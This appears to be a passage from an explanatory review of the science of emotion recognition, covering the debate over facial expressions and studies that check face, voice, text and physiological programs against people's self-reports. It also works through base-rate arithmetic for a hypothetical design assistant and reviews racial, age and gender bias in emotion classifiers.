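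Le Mau and colleagues also measured how much viewers rely on the face. Some people rated the photograph alone, and others rated it together with its scene. Ratings of the scene alone predicted the combined ratings better (a median correlation of 0.84) than ratings of the face alone did (0.66). The scene had the larger effect for every emotion except anger. The faces added some information, but viewers mostly took the emotional meaning from the scene.

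The study is limited because actors posing for a still camera need not feel the emotion they convey, and a still picture leaves out timing. Barrett co-wrote it, so it comes from one side of the dispute. Still, the prototypes did poorly with skilled performers trying to be understood, which ought to be a favourable case for them.

Babies' faces do not closely match the prototypes either. In a study of one-year-olds that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers held the babies' arms to make them angry. Of these babies, 24% made the proposed anger face and 54% made the proposed surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 37% made the proposed joy face and 13% made the proposed fear face.

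The appraisal account, a different theory set out in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019), would predict many of these overlaps. It holds that individual elements of an expression result from a person's evaluations of what is happening. Lowered brows (AU4), for example, might go with the judgement that something is in the way. That judgement can be part of anger or of working on a hard layout problem, and a camera would record the same AU4 in both cases.

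### Other cultures

The strongest test of whether emotional expressions are universal would be to film people in remote societies during emotional events and code their facial movements. When Barrett and colleagues looked for such studies in 2019, they found none. Most of the evidence comes from recognition experiments, in which researchers show people photographs and ask what the person in them feels.

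Ekman came close to the stronger test in New Guinea. He read short stories to Fore people in the eastern highlands and asked them to show how their own face would look in each situation. Thirty-four American students then watched videos of nine of these people and chose among six emotions, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The students identified happiness in 73% of cases, sadness in 68%, anger in 51% and disgust in 46%, but surprise in only 27% and fear in 18%. For at least four emotions, then, two very distant cultures share some idea of how a face should look. However, the students were judging deliberate poses by only nine people.

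Larger recognition experiments have often supported Ekman's theory. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites one that covered 27 countries and found significant agreement about which of the six faces goes with which emotion. Studies of small-scale societies have given the theory less support. When Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of New Guinea, labeled Ekman's own photographs of the Fore, their labels matched his no more often than chance. They read the wide-eyed, gasping face, the proposed signal of fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

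Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Many experiments give people a short list of emotion words and ask them to match one to a face. Participants can then rule words out, and the list suggests which distinctions to look for. According to Barrett and colleagues, people tested this way appear to recognize even invented emotions with made-up facial cues. Agreement tends to fall when people describe a face in their own words. Developers make the same choice when they decide whether annotators should pick from seven labels or write freely.

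Even a movement that people in many places recognise can have different uses. Quickly raising the eyebrows is a friendly greeting in some cultures and means "yes" in Samoa, while in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other.

### The case for richer patterns

Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Alan Cowen, who worked with him and later founded Hume AI, think the older research looked for too few emotions and matched each to a single facial expression. *Semantic Space Theory* (Cowen and Keltner, 2021) presents their alternative, a computational approach that starts with a wide range of behaviour and uses statistical analysis to determine how many distinct patterns it contains, which concepts describe them best, and whether they have sharp boundaries or blend into one another.

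Their argument weakens some of the evidence against reading faces. If angry people scowl 35% of the time and otherwise press their lips together or narrow their eyes, a study that counts only scowls will report 35% reliability, even if a better list of expressions would detect most of the anger. Low scores for the six prototypes could mean that the prototypes are bad and that faces still carry a good deal of information about feelings.

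Cowen, Keltner and colleagues applied the approach worldwide in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They used a neural network to score 16 kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify what each video was about. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. The study was much larger and more varied than an experiment with a few dozen students, and it used ordinary videos rather than recordings of people posing on request in a laboratory.

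However, this result does not show that an assistant can tell what someone feels from their face. The network learned to recognise 16 expressions from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India, so it measured perceived emotion. Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The result also concerns averages over millions of clips. An expression can be more common at weddings than elsewhere in every region of the world and still be a poor guide to how a particular guest feels.

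In their review, Barrett and colleagues responded to the proposal of twenty or more expressions. They think research on the additional emotions has the same weaknesses as research on the original six, because it mostly uses the same methods. There is also far less of it. A literature search for facial expression together with the original six emotions returned over 700 entries, while a similar search for others, including love, shame and interest, returned fewer than 70.

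The actor study gives both sides some support. Le Mau and colleagues had an algorithm group the scenes by their emotional ratings, and chose the grouping in which the faces within each group were most alike. This gave 80 groups, 34 of which had faces that were at least moderately similar. Cowen and Keltner could take this as a sign that there are many more patterns than the old list of emotions allows. But only one of the 34 resembled a traditional emotion (fear), and ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four faces, too few to establish a general pattern.

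Both sides concede more than their slogans suggest. Keltner, writing with Daniel Cordaro in 2017, stated that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, and that faces carry a great deal of social information. They also accept that facial movements might become diagnostic if researchers measured them in detail, over time and together with the context. The two sides still disagree about how much of the variation follows a regular pattern that holds for people in general. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on the dispute, argues that the cross-cultural studies refute the extreme version of each position, which lets both sides keep claiming to have won.

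Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle the matter. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) explains why it has not. The 2026 article by Barrett and others compared machine learning studies from the two camps. According to InternetUA, it concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers gave them. Barrett and her co-authors propose testing the same varied data under both theories, along with voice, words and context. That seems right, and both camps could accept it, because neither now defends the simple rule that a scowl means anger.

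### Programs checked against users' own reports

In 2005, a program scored the *Mona Lisa* as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News. Those scores can't be checked against what she felt. A few researchers have run emotion recognition on living people and then asked them how they felt. Three recent studies of this kind come fairly close to the situation of someone using an assistant.

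In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot. A neural network called SilNet analysed their faces, and one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models analysed their words. After each conversation, the participants chose the emotion they had felt from a chart of valence and arousal.

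The network's estimates matched the participants' reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six emotions. This figure excludes reports of states that the network could not output, such as calm or attention, which seems to leave 21 conversations, 5 of which the network got right. Random guessing would get at least 5 of 21 right about a quarter of the time, so the study does not show that the network was better than guessing. The analysis of words was right in 45% of all 40 conversations, choosing from a longer list of states.

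The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. SilNet reported disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, although most participants described themselves as happy, calm or attentive. It classified five of the eight who reported attention as disgusted. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face", meaning that people talking to a machine concentrate and look serious even when enjoying themselves. That explanation is plausible, and this is the mistake to worry about with the designer. But the researchers did not have human observers label the same faces, so they cannot rule out that SilNet simply over-reports disgust.

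Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general multimodal model, describe people's emotions in a sentence or two. In their first study, the model described the emotions in 36 video clips of people doing crafts with a robot's help, and the researchers compared its descriptions with those of human observers. In their second study, 40 participants put together bags of sweets while a robot fetched the materials and sometimes stopped too far away. The researchers compared the model's descriptions with what the participants wrote about their own feelings.

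The comparison uses cosine similarity. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and two lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1. Gemini's descriptions scored 0.860 against the observers' and 0.693 against the participants' own. This drop would be expected if Gemini and the observers have the same visible evidence and neither has access to the feeling itself.

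These numbers are not percentages of correct answers, and any two short texts about a person doing a task will probably score fairly high. A crude baseline that combined a conventional emotion classifier with an object detector, producing lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair", scored 0.771 against the observers. Hong and colleagues do not give the score for a description paired with another participant's report. The tasks also differed between the two studies, so part of the drop may come from the tasks rather than from the difference between felt and perceived emotion.

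When the researchers made Gemini choose a single emotion from a list of seven, its answers were not significantly closer to the observers' than the conventional classifier's were (0.808 against 0.799). Gemini's advantage came from recognising objects and writing full sentences, in which it could describe a person as showing "concentration and focus". The list of seven has no word for concentration, so a system limited to it could not describe the designer's scowl that way.

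In the third study, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that took a bend and then braked for a stop sign, in some runs with a pedestrian crossing. Throughout the ride, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. Their comfort dropped in the bend and under braking, and with the more dynamic of two driving styles, the pedestrian doubled the drop.

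Participants' faces showed little of the discomfort they reported with the knob. Of the 24 participants whose faces the software could analyse, 15 had no detectable facial reaction to the critical event. Among the other nine, eight showed "happy" and four showed "surprise" (some showed both). Fear was never the dominant emotion. Perhaps they smiled out of relief or amusement, since nobody could be run over in a simulator, and reporting discomfort is not the same as feeling fear. But a system that looked for fear to make the car drive more gently would have found none, and it might have interpreted the smiles as approval. In an earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues cite, software classified 94.3% of about 31,000 images as neutral and none as fearful.

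The three studies analysed 84 participants in total, all in laboratories and none doing design work. The models are also dated. Dragut and colleagues chose SilNet partly for its simplicity, and Google has replaced Gemini 2.5. A better model would probably agree more closely with human observers. But it could not detect a feeling that does not show on the face, as with the 15 riders whose faces did not change, unless it also used the situation or other signals such as words and voice.

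Self-report is also an imperfect measure. People may not notice an emotion or may have trouble putting it into words, a difficulty psychologists call alexithymia. Dragut and colleagues asked participants for a single emotion after five minutes of talk, though their feelings could have changed several times in that period. They also asked which emotion the robot had been trying to evoke before asking which one participants had felt, which may have nudged polite people towards the intended answer. In the second round, when the robot tried to make everyone happy, 12 of 20 said they had felt happy. Hong and colleagues collected self-reports after the robot's delivery had ended, by which time any early irritation may have passed. The knob in the driving simulator avoids this delay but records only comfort.

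Studies could clear up much of this by recording the program's estimate, several observers' judgements and the person's own report of the same moment. Disagreement between the program and the observers would show how much better the program could get. If the observers also disagreed with the person, that would show how much of the feeling no program could infer from the face alone, at least if it reads faces as people do.

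### What a scowl is worth when anger is rare

Even if a face detector never made a mistake and a designer always reported her feelings correctly, her scowl could still be a poor sign of anger. How likely she is to be angry when she scowls depends on the base rate, which is how common anger is regardless of her expression.

In this example, the designer's working day has 2,000 short moments, and she is angry in 5% of them. She scowls in 35% of her angry moments, the figure reported for Western studies, and in 10% of the rest because she is concentrating, squinting or thinking about something else. The 5% and the 10% are invented for illustration.

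| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Angry** | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| **Not angry** | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | 225 | 1,775 | 2,000 |

Suppose a woman is angry on 100 of 2,000 occasions, and scowls on 35 of those 100 and on 190 of the other 1,900. She is angry during only 35 of her 225 scowls, or about 16%. An assistant that apologised whenever she scowled would do so 190 times when she wasn't angry. A scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 16%, but the absence of one lowers it only to a little under 4%.

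The invented 10% is close to the rate the actor study implies. About 30% of the 128 anger scenes, or some 38, produced a scowl, and roughly as many scowls came from the other 476 scenes, a rate of 8%. If people are angry in 5% of moments, those rates again mean that about 16% of scowls go with anger. The actors' scowls went with anger half the time only because a fifth of the scenes were angry ones, a much higher share than most people encounter in a working day.

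A real detector's errors make the result worse. If it catches 80% of scowls and wrongly reports one in 5% of moments without a scowl (two more invented rates), the person is angry in only 12% of the moments when it reports a scowl.

Knowing the person can help more than a better detector would. If this designer scowls in only 2% of her calm moments, she is angry 48% of the times she scowls. If she frowns whenever she concentrates, and so scowls in 30% of her calm moments, she is angry only 6% of the times she scowls. Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers record individuals in depth, across many situations, to learn how each one expresses emotion. An assistant that did this could interpret its user's face better, but it would have to collect a long record of the user's face and feelings.

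The situation makes at least as much difference. With the original rates for scowling, the probability of anger after a scowl changes with the base rate like this:

| Anger before seeing the face | Anger after seeing a scowl |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 78% |

If the assistant has just deleted an hour of the designer's work, the bottom row may be correct. In that case the assistant hardly needs the camera, because it can draw the same conclusion from the deletion.

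## Voice, words and bodily signals

An assistant often has evidence besides the camera and its own last action. The designer speaks or types to it, and her watch may record her pulse. In general, the sound of a voice and the body's reactions reflect arousal, while words reflect valence.

### The sound of a voice

Traditional speech programs measure pitch, loudness and the mix of frequencies many times a second, along with timing, such as speaking rate and the length of pauses. They summarize these measurements as averages and ranges, then pass them to a classifier. Newer programs feed the sound to a large network already trained on many hours of speech, which outputs a long list of unnamed numbers, much as an image encoder does for a face. Nobody has found a set of measurements that reliably separates the emotions. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under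 Tone-Word Conflict*, attribute this to how much speech varies with the speaker, the words and the speaking rate.

Rage and delight can both make a voice louder, higher and faster, so the typical failure is to detect that someone is worked up but not whether they are pleased. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, wrote a neutral and a frustrated version of each of 353 test questions and had a speech synthesiser read both versions in a calm and a frustrated voice. A separate program rated the frustrated voice higher on arousal in 76% of the pairs. Its ratings of valence, or how pleasant the voice sounded, barely changed, and they shifted slightly in the wrong direction, towards pleasant.

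People could hear the difference, though not easily. When the wording was neutral, ten listeners judged 65.3% of the excerpts correctly, against 50% for guessing. The eight voice models in the study, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did far worse, labelling the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips with neutral wording. When the wording was frustrated, they detected frustration in roughly 40% to 75% of clips. Seven of the eight could recognise strong acted anger, so those models can detect some emotion from tone.

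Luo and colleagues could examine the internal activity of two of the models. Using activity from the part that processes sound, a simple classifier could tell the frustrated reading of a question from the calm one 67% and 69% of the time. By the point where the models begin to answer, the signal had mostly faded, and accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%, the latter no better than chance. The voices were synthetic and the frustration mild, so a real user might be easier to read. But these models would probably classify the designer as calm if she said "show me the next version" through gritted teeth.

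Older results are similar. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models emotionally neutral sentences spoken in emotional tones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, it got 15.7%. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that later models were still weak at naming an emotion from a voice, especially when given a long list of overlapping labels.

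Part of the difficulty lies in the labels. For many speech collections, researchers tell a speaker which emotion to act and treat that instruction as the correct answer, so the label records neither what the speaker felt nor what listeners perceived. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied 6,902 Italian recordings of this kind, each judged by five listeners. Individual listeners named the acted emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common of the five answers matched it 79.1% of the time. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the clips. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, and joy with surprise.

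### What the user says or writes

A language model can estimate the emotion in a message with no special training. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) reports results on texts by American service workers, who answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words, then rated their own valence and arousal. A system built on GPT-5 gave estimates that correlated with these self-reports at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. Those are good results for felt emotion, but the workers were asked to write about their feelings, and a message like "Make the logo bigger" contains much less evidence of emotion.

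Emotions are harder to identify in ordinary posts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked each post as neutral or chose the emotions it expressed from a list of 27. The pooled answers of five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, reached a macro F1 of 0.40 against the writers' labels. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and other readers 0.28. Models and people both did well when a post contained a word like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, for which the writer had marked love, excitement and optimism.

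Many of the misread posts used emotional wording, though their writers had marked them neutral. People may write about an emotional subject after their feelings about it have passed, or without ever having had any. This matters a good deal for creative work, where a novelist dictating a funeral scene may be cheerful.

Scoring a text sentence by sentence and averaging the results can also hide strong feelings, because opposite scores cancel. Suppose the designer writes "I love the lettering. I hate the colours", and a program scores the sentences +0.8 and −0.8. The average is 0, the same as for "Here is the file". Averaging the scores without their signs gives 0.8, which at least shows that she has strong views. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes this effect in 351,734 stories about relationships. The correlation between how complex and how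 emotional a story was came to −0.061 when opposite feelings cancelled, and 0.186 or 0.220 when they did not. All three correlations are weak, but they support different conclusions about the same stories.

### Observers' labels against speakers' own

The listeners in Luo's and Giordano's studies judged other people's voices. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) asked whether a program trained on such judgements can predict what speakers report feeling.

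Researchers trained one audio model and two text models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 podcast segments (237 hours) with observers' ratings of valence and arousal. They tested the models on two other collections that also contain self-reports. MuSE has 273 monologues, in which people spoke alone for about two minutes and rated their state straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations, watched the recordings and rated their own emotions in 2,411 segments. The scores are concordance correlations (1 is perfect).

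| Test | Against observers' ratings | Against speakers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal from sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence from sound | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| MuSE, valence from text | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal from sound | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence from sound | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the audio model could predict how excited a speaker seemed but not how excited the speaker felt. Human observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal, so even a model that matched the observers perfectly would fail to predict felt arousal. After extra training on IEMOCAP's self-reports, the best arousal score on MuSE rose only to 0.13, and the audio model's valence score fell from 0.26 to 0.04. An off-the-shelf language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal.

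IEMOCAP looks much better, but its actors rated themselves after watching the recordings, so they were partly observers of their own performance. The designer's state at her desk is closer to what MuSE measured.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that prediction worked when a passage's content mattered personally to the speaker. They had gpt-oss-20B score each passage from 1 to 5 for this personal importance, considering, for example, whether it described a real event in the speaker's life or a hypothetical one. For passages scored 5, the same model predicted self-reported valence at 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For passages scored 1 or 2, the results were near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

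The researchers argue that personal significance is not just emotional intensity, because the scores hardly correlated with valence. But that correlation would be near zero even if the significant passages were simply the most extreme ones, since weddings and bereavements both matter a great deal to people and sit at opposite ends of the valence scale. High concordance is also easier to achieve on extreme cases, because an error of a given size lowers it less when the true values are spread widely. Under either reading, a program that does well when someone talks about a divorce may do less well on most remarks about a poster draft.

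### Eyes, pulse, skin and brain

Bodily signals are harder to fake than a smile, and they mostly track arousal. An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. Pupils widen with excitement, but also with mental effort and in dim light. Heart rate can rise with fear, joy or exercise. Skin conductance sensors on the fingers detect tiny changes in sweat, and software separates the slow background level from quick peaks, then counts and measures the peaks. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, where blinks and clenched jaws can easily mask brain activity.

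Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, recorded all of these except heartbeat, plus facial movements, from 73 people. After reading a sentence or two of background, each person watched 84 short clips of actors expressing emotions and rated how they themselves felt. The researchers sorted the ratings into low, medium and high groups and trained simple classifiers to predict the group. Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.33.

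| Signal | Felt arousal | Felt valence |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Eye tracking | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Facial action units | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Skin conductance | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Eyes, face and skin together | 0.46 | 0.45 |

As expected, eye tracking predicts arousal much better than valence. Skin conductance, the textbook measure of arousal, barely beats guessing, perhaps because few people sweat during a few seconds of acted emotion. These results come from baseline models with little tuning, and better models would improve them. The best result came from a cap with 63 electrodes, which few people would wear for a task like designing a poster.

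Sekiavandi and colleagues say that combining signals improved recognition, and it did slightly for participants' ratings of what the actors were expressing. Surprisingly, the last row shows that for what participants felt, the three signals together did no better than the best one alone.

### Combining cues that disagree

Early fusion, one of the two main ways to combine cues, joins the measurements first, so that one model can learn patterns across the brows, the tone and the words. Peng and colleagues built such a system for speech. It extracts one stream of numbers for the sound and another for the words, keeps the strongest moments of each, and passes both to an attention layer, which learns which inputs to weigh most heavily. The drawback of early fusion is that every labelled training example must contain all the signals.

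Late fusion runs a separate program for each cue and combines their estimates with weights. It is easier to build and inspect, and the weights can determine the result when the estimates conflict. For example, if the designer scowls at the draft and says "Great, thanks," the face program might put her valence at −0.6 and the text program at +0.7, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Weight on face | Weight on words | Combined valence |
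|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.21 |

The sign flips when the face gets more than about 54% of the weight. Nothing about the designer changes between the rows, but an assistant using the first row would carry on, while one using the last row might apologise.

Developers can set the weights from each program's past errors. Sathyanjana (2025) did this for face and voice in an undergraduate thesis, *Multimodal Emotional State Recognition for Personalized Responses*, weighting each by the inverse of its mean squared error against the person's self-reports. The same method works for words. If the face program's error for this designer has been 0.16 and the text program's 0.04, the inverses are 6.25 and 25, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and her combined valence is +0.44. If the errors were swapped, it would be −0.34. In the robot study, words matched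 people's reports more often than faces did, so this rule would probably have given the words more weight.

Averaging also hides the conflict between signals. The middle row gives +0.05, which looks like indifference, but a scowl with "Great, thanks" is more likely to be sarcasm, politeness or a pleased person concentrating. Peng and colleagues collected 378 synthetic clips with conflicting signals, including "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you" in the flat voice of someone forced to congratulate a person they dislike. Existing recognisers did far worse on these clips than on ordinary speech, because many rely on the literal words.

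### Calibrating to one person

Calibration, in its simplest form, compares a person with her usual self. Suppose, for illustration, that the designer normally speaks at a pitch of 200 hertz and varies by about 10. A pitch of 220 is then above her normal by twice her usual variation, but it is ordinary for a colleague who always speaks at 220. This kind of calibration requires recordings of ordinary moments but no emotion labels. Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, corrected pupil size in this way, using each person's neutral trials, and also logged the light in the room.

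A program can use a person's baseline to detect that her signals have changed, but it also needs her self-reports to learn what the change means, ideally for every state it is supposed to recognise. Sathyanjana collected self-reports from ten people during fifteen tasks, including a version of Flappy Bird with broken controls, to make them angry, and a video of someone yawning, to bore them. Combining face and voice with weights set for each person matched the self-reports better than either cue alone, by 34% over the face and 6.5% over the voice. The weights came from these same tasks, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and a 6.5% gain with ten people is small.

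Seikavandi and colleagues got a larger gain from a personality questionnaire. They used the same 73 participants as the table above but grouped the ratings differently. Gaze alone scored 0.36 for felt arousal, which is close to guessing, and adding five personality scores raised this to 0.52. However, the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. Five scores are nearly enough to identify someone, so the model may have learned that a given participant usually reports feeling calm. The researchers added random noise to the scores to discourage this. If it happened anyway, the gain would come from each person's reporting habits and would vanish with a new user.

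The service workers' essays, which average 20 entries per person, provide a test outside the laboratory. Showing a language model 15 of a writer's own earlier entries and ratings, instead of examples from other people, raised the correlation for valence from 0.629 to 0.647, but a different prompt that used only other people's entries reached 0.657. Personal examples may matter more for arousal, since Hryhoryeva and colleagues attributed much of their final system's strong arousal score to its results for people whose earlier entries it had.

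The researchers' best models for forecasting how a person's next rating would change ignored what the person had written and used their recent ratings. A simple rule based only on the last rating did nearly as well, presumably because people who report a very bad day tend to report a better one next. None of these three studies tested a calibrated face, voice or pupil model during someone's ordinary working week, when they might have a cold, be using a new headset or have slept badly.

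## People whom emotion recognition misreads more often

Most scores for emotion recognition are averages over everyone in a test. Two groups can have the same accuracy even if the program wrongly labels people in one group as angry twice as often, because accuracy counts a missed emotion and a false one equally. In this invented example, a program judges 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the researchers know who is really angry.

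| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry people | 100 | 100 |
| Angry people the program calls angry | 40 | 80 |
| People who are not angry | 900 | 900 |
| People who are not angry but whom the program calls angry | 40 | 80 |
| Correct answers overall | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The program misses 40 more angry people in group A than in group B, but it raises 40 more false alarms in group B, so the total number of errors is the same. Precision is also the same, since half of the "angry" labels are right in each group. But a calm person in group B has an 8.9% chance of being labelled "angry", against 4.4% in group A. An assistant that apologised to everyone labelled angry would interrupt calm people in group B twice as often.

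Researchers use several fairness measures, and each describes this program differently:

- **Demographic parity** compares how often each group receives a label. The program calls 8% of group A angry and 16% of group B.
- **Equal opportunity** compares how often the program detects an emotion that is present. Here group A does worse, at 40% against 80%.
- **Equalised odds** compares detection rates and false-alarm rates together, so it registers both problems.
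- **Treatment equality** compares the mix of errors, which is 60 misses to 40 false alarms in group A and 20 to 80 in group B.

The size of a gap also depends on whether one subtracts the rates or divides them. The gap of 4.4 percentage points means that one rate is double the other. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found the same effect in vision-language models' judgements of people in hiring, legal and medical questions. Where adverse labels were rare, a small gap could mean that one group received them several times as often as another. The false-alarm rate is probably the most important figure for the designer's assistant, since an unneeded apology is the error she would notice.

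### Gaps by race, age and gender

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. According to Rhue's summary in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Face++ scored Black faces as twice as angry as white faces on average, and Microsoft scored them as three times as contemptuous. Racial differences remained between players who smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's gap disappeared as the smiles widened, so it mostly affected ambiguous expressions, which people working at a computer probably make often.

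Later tests have found accuracy gaps in other programs. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) tested the commercial program FaceReader and the open-source DeepFace on studio photographs of white and Taiwanese people posing emotions, using only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. FaceReader was right on 99.6% of the white faces and 89.0% of the Taiwanese ones, even though the researchers used its East Asian model for the Taiwanese faces. DeepFace scored 87.1% and 76.5%. FaceReader had little trouble with happiness, but it recognised anger in 55 of 56 angry white faces and only 22 of 34 angry Taiwanese ones.

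FaceReader was also less accurate on older Taiwanese faces. It was right on 91.8% of the younger adults' faces and 77.3% of the older adults', and it recognised only 3 of 12 angry older faces, a very small sample. Skill at posing may explain part of the age gap, because one of the two Taiwanese collections showed professional performers, and FaceReader did much better on it than on the other, in which 41 of the 61 people were older adults.

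Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, looked for false readings of negative emotion. They tested two recognisers, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, using FairFace, a photo collection with balanced race labels that observers assigned. They then checked a sample of the results by eye to see which faces were smiling or neutral. The table covers faces that the recognisers had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

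| Observed race | Actually smiling | Actually neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

When a program gave a Black person's face a negative label, the face was smiling or neutral 84% of the time, compared with 56% for a white person's face. All the differences from white faces are statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino faces.

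Khan and Stinson conclude that the programs were more likely to see negative emotion in people of colour who were smiling, but their figures don't quite show that. The figures give the chance that a face labelled negative is smiling, whereas a smiling user cares about the chance of being labelled negative. If one group's photographs contain more smiles, a larger share of that group's negative labels will fall on smiling faces even if the program treats every smile alike. The conclusion is still plausible, and it agrees with Rhue's.

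More accurate models are not necessarily fairer. Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained seven models on a pool of four datasets that included AffectNet and RAF-DB. They gave each model a bias score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more bias, based on the emotion it handled least fairly under each of the four fairness measures above. A vision transformer (a modern type of image network) averaged 59.2% accuracy across emotions and had the worst bias score, 19.0. An older network, ResNet, averaged 54.7% and had the best, 14.6. The most accurate model averaged 62.4% and scored 15.5.

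For every model, race produced larger gaps than age. On equal opportunity, the worst emotion scored 19 to 27 for race and 6 to 10 for age. The low figures for age may not hold for older users, because 98.6% of the pictures showed people who appeared to be between 16 and 53. The models also detected some emotions better in one gender than the other, whereas Li, Yeh and Huang found no gender difference in overall accuracy. The invented table shows how both can be true.

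*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* tested vision-language models on four datasets and found that all of them leaned heavily towards "happy" and often missed fear, disgust and anger almost entirely. A model that never reports anger would look fair on a measure of how often each group is wrongly labelled angry. *FAIR_XAI* (2026), an audit of vision-language models that assess wellbeing, found that some models showed zero bias only because they gave everyone the same answer.

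### Too few pictures, biased labels and resting faces

Emotion recognition can misread a group more often because few of the training pictures show its members. Software that estimated race classified about 59% of the faces in Hosseini and colleagues' pool as white, and only about one picture in a thousand showed a Black person whom annotators had labelled fearful. Mistakes on such rare pictures add almost nothing to the error that training reduces. Of the training pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled, 4% showed people with the darkest skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) found that darker tones are strongly underrepresented even in datasets built to test fairness, so audits are also least reliable for the people most at risk.

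Labellers may also read the same expression differently on different faces. In *Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set for Use as Stimuli*, people recognised anger more accurately on men's faces than on women's, and the difference was large in both sets of photographs. In one set, they recognised sadness better on women's faces. The anger result could reflect a stereotype, or the male actors may simply have posed anger more clearly. Khan and Stinson cite research in schools that found people were more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. However, *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set* found that adults named children's posed expressions equally well whatever the child's race or gender. That result is about accuracy and doesn't show whether the adults' mistakes leaned towards anger.

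In Hosseini and colleagues' pool, annotators had labelled about 10.6% of the men's faces angry and 3.7% of the women's. A network can therefore reduce its training penalty by treating signs of maleness as weak evidence of anger, which would matter most when the face is ambiguous. Black faces were not labelled angry more often than white faces (about 7% compared with 8%). This doesn't rule out biased labelling, because nobody knows how many people in each group were really angry.

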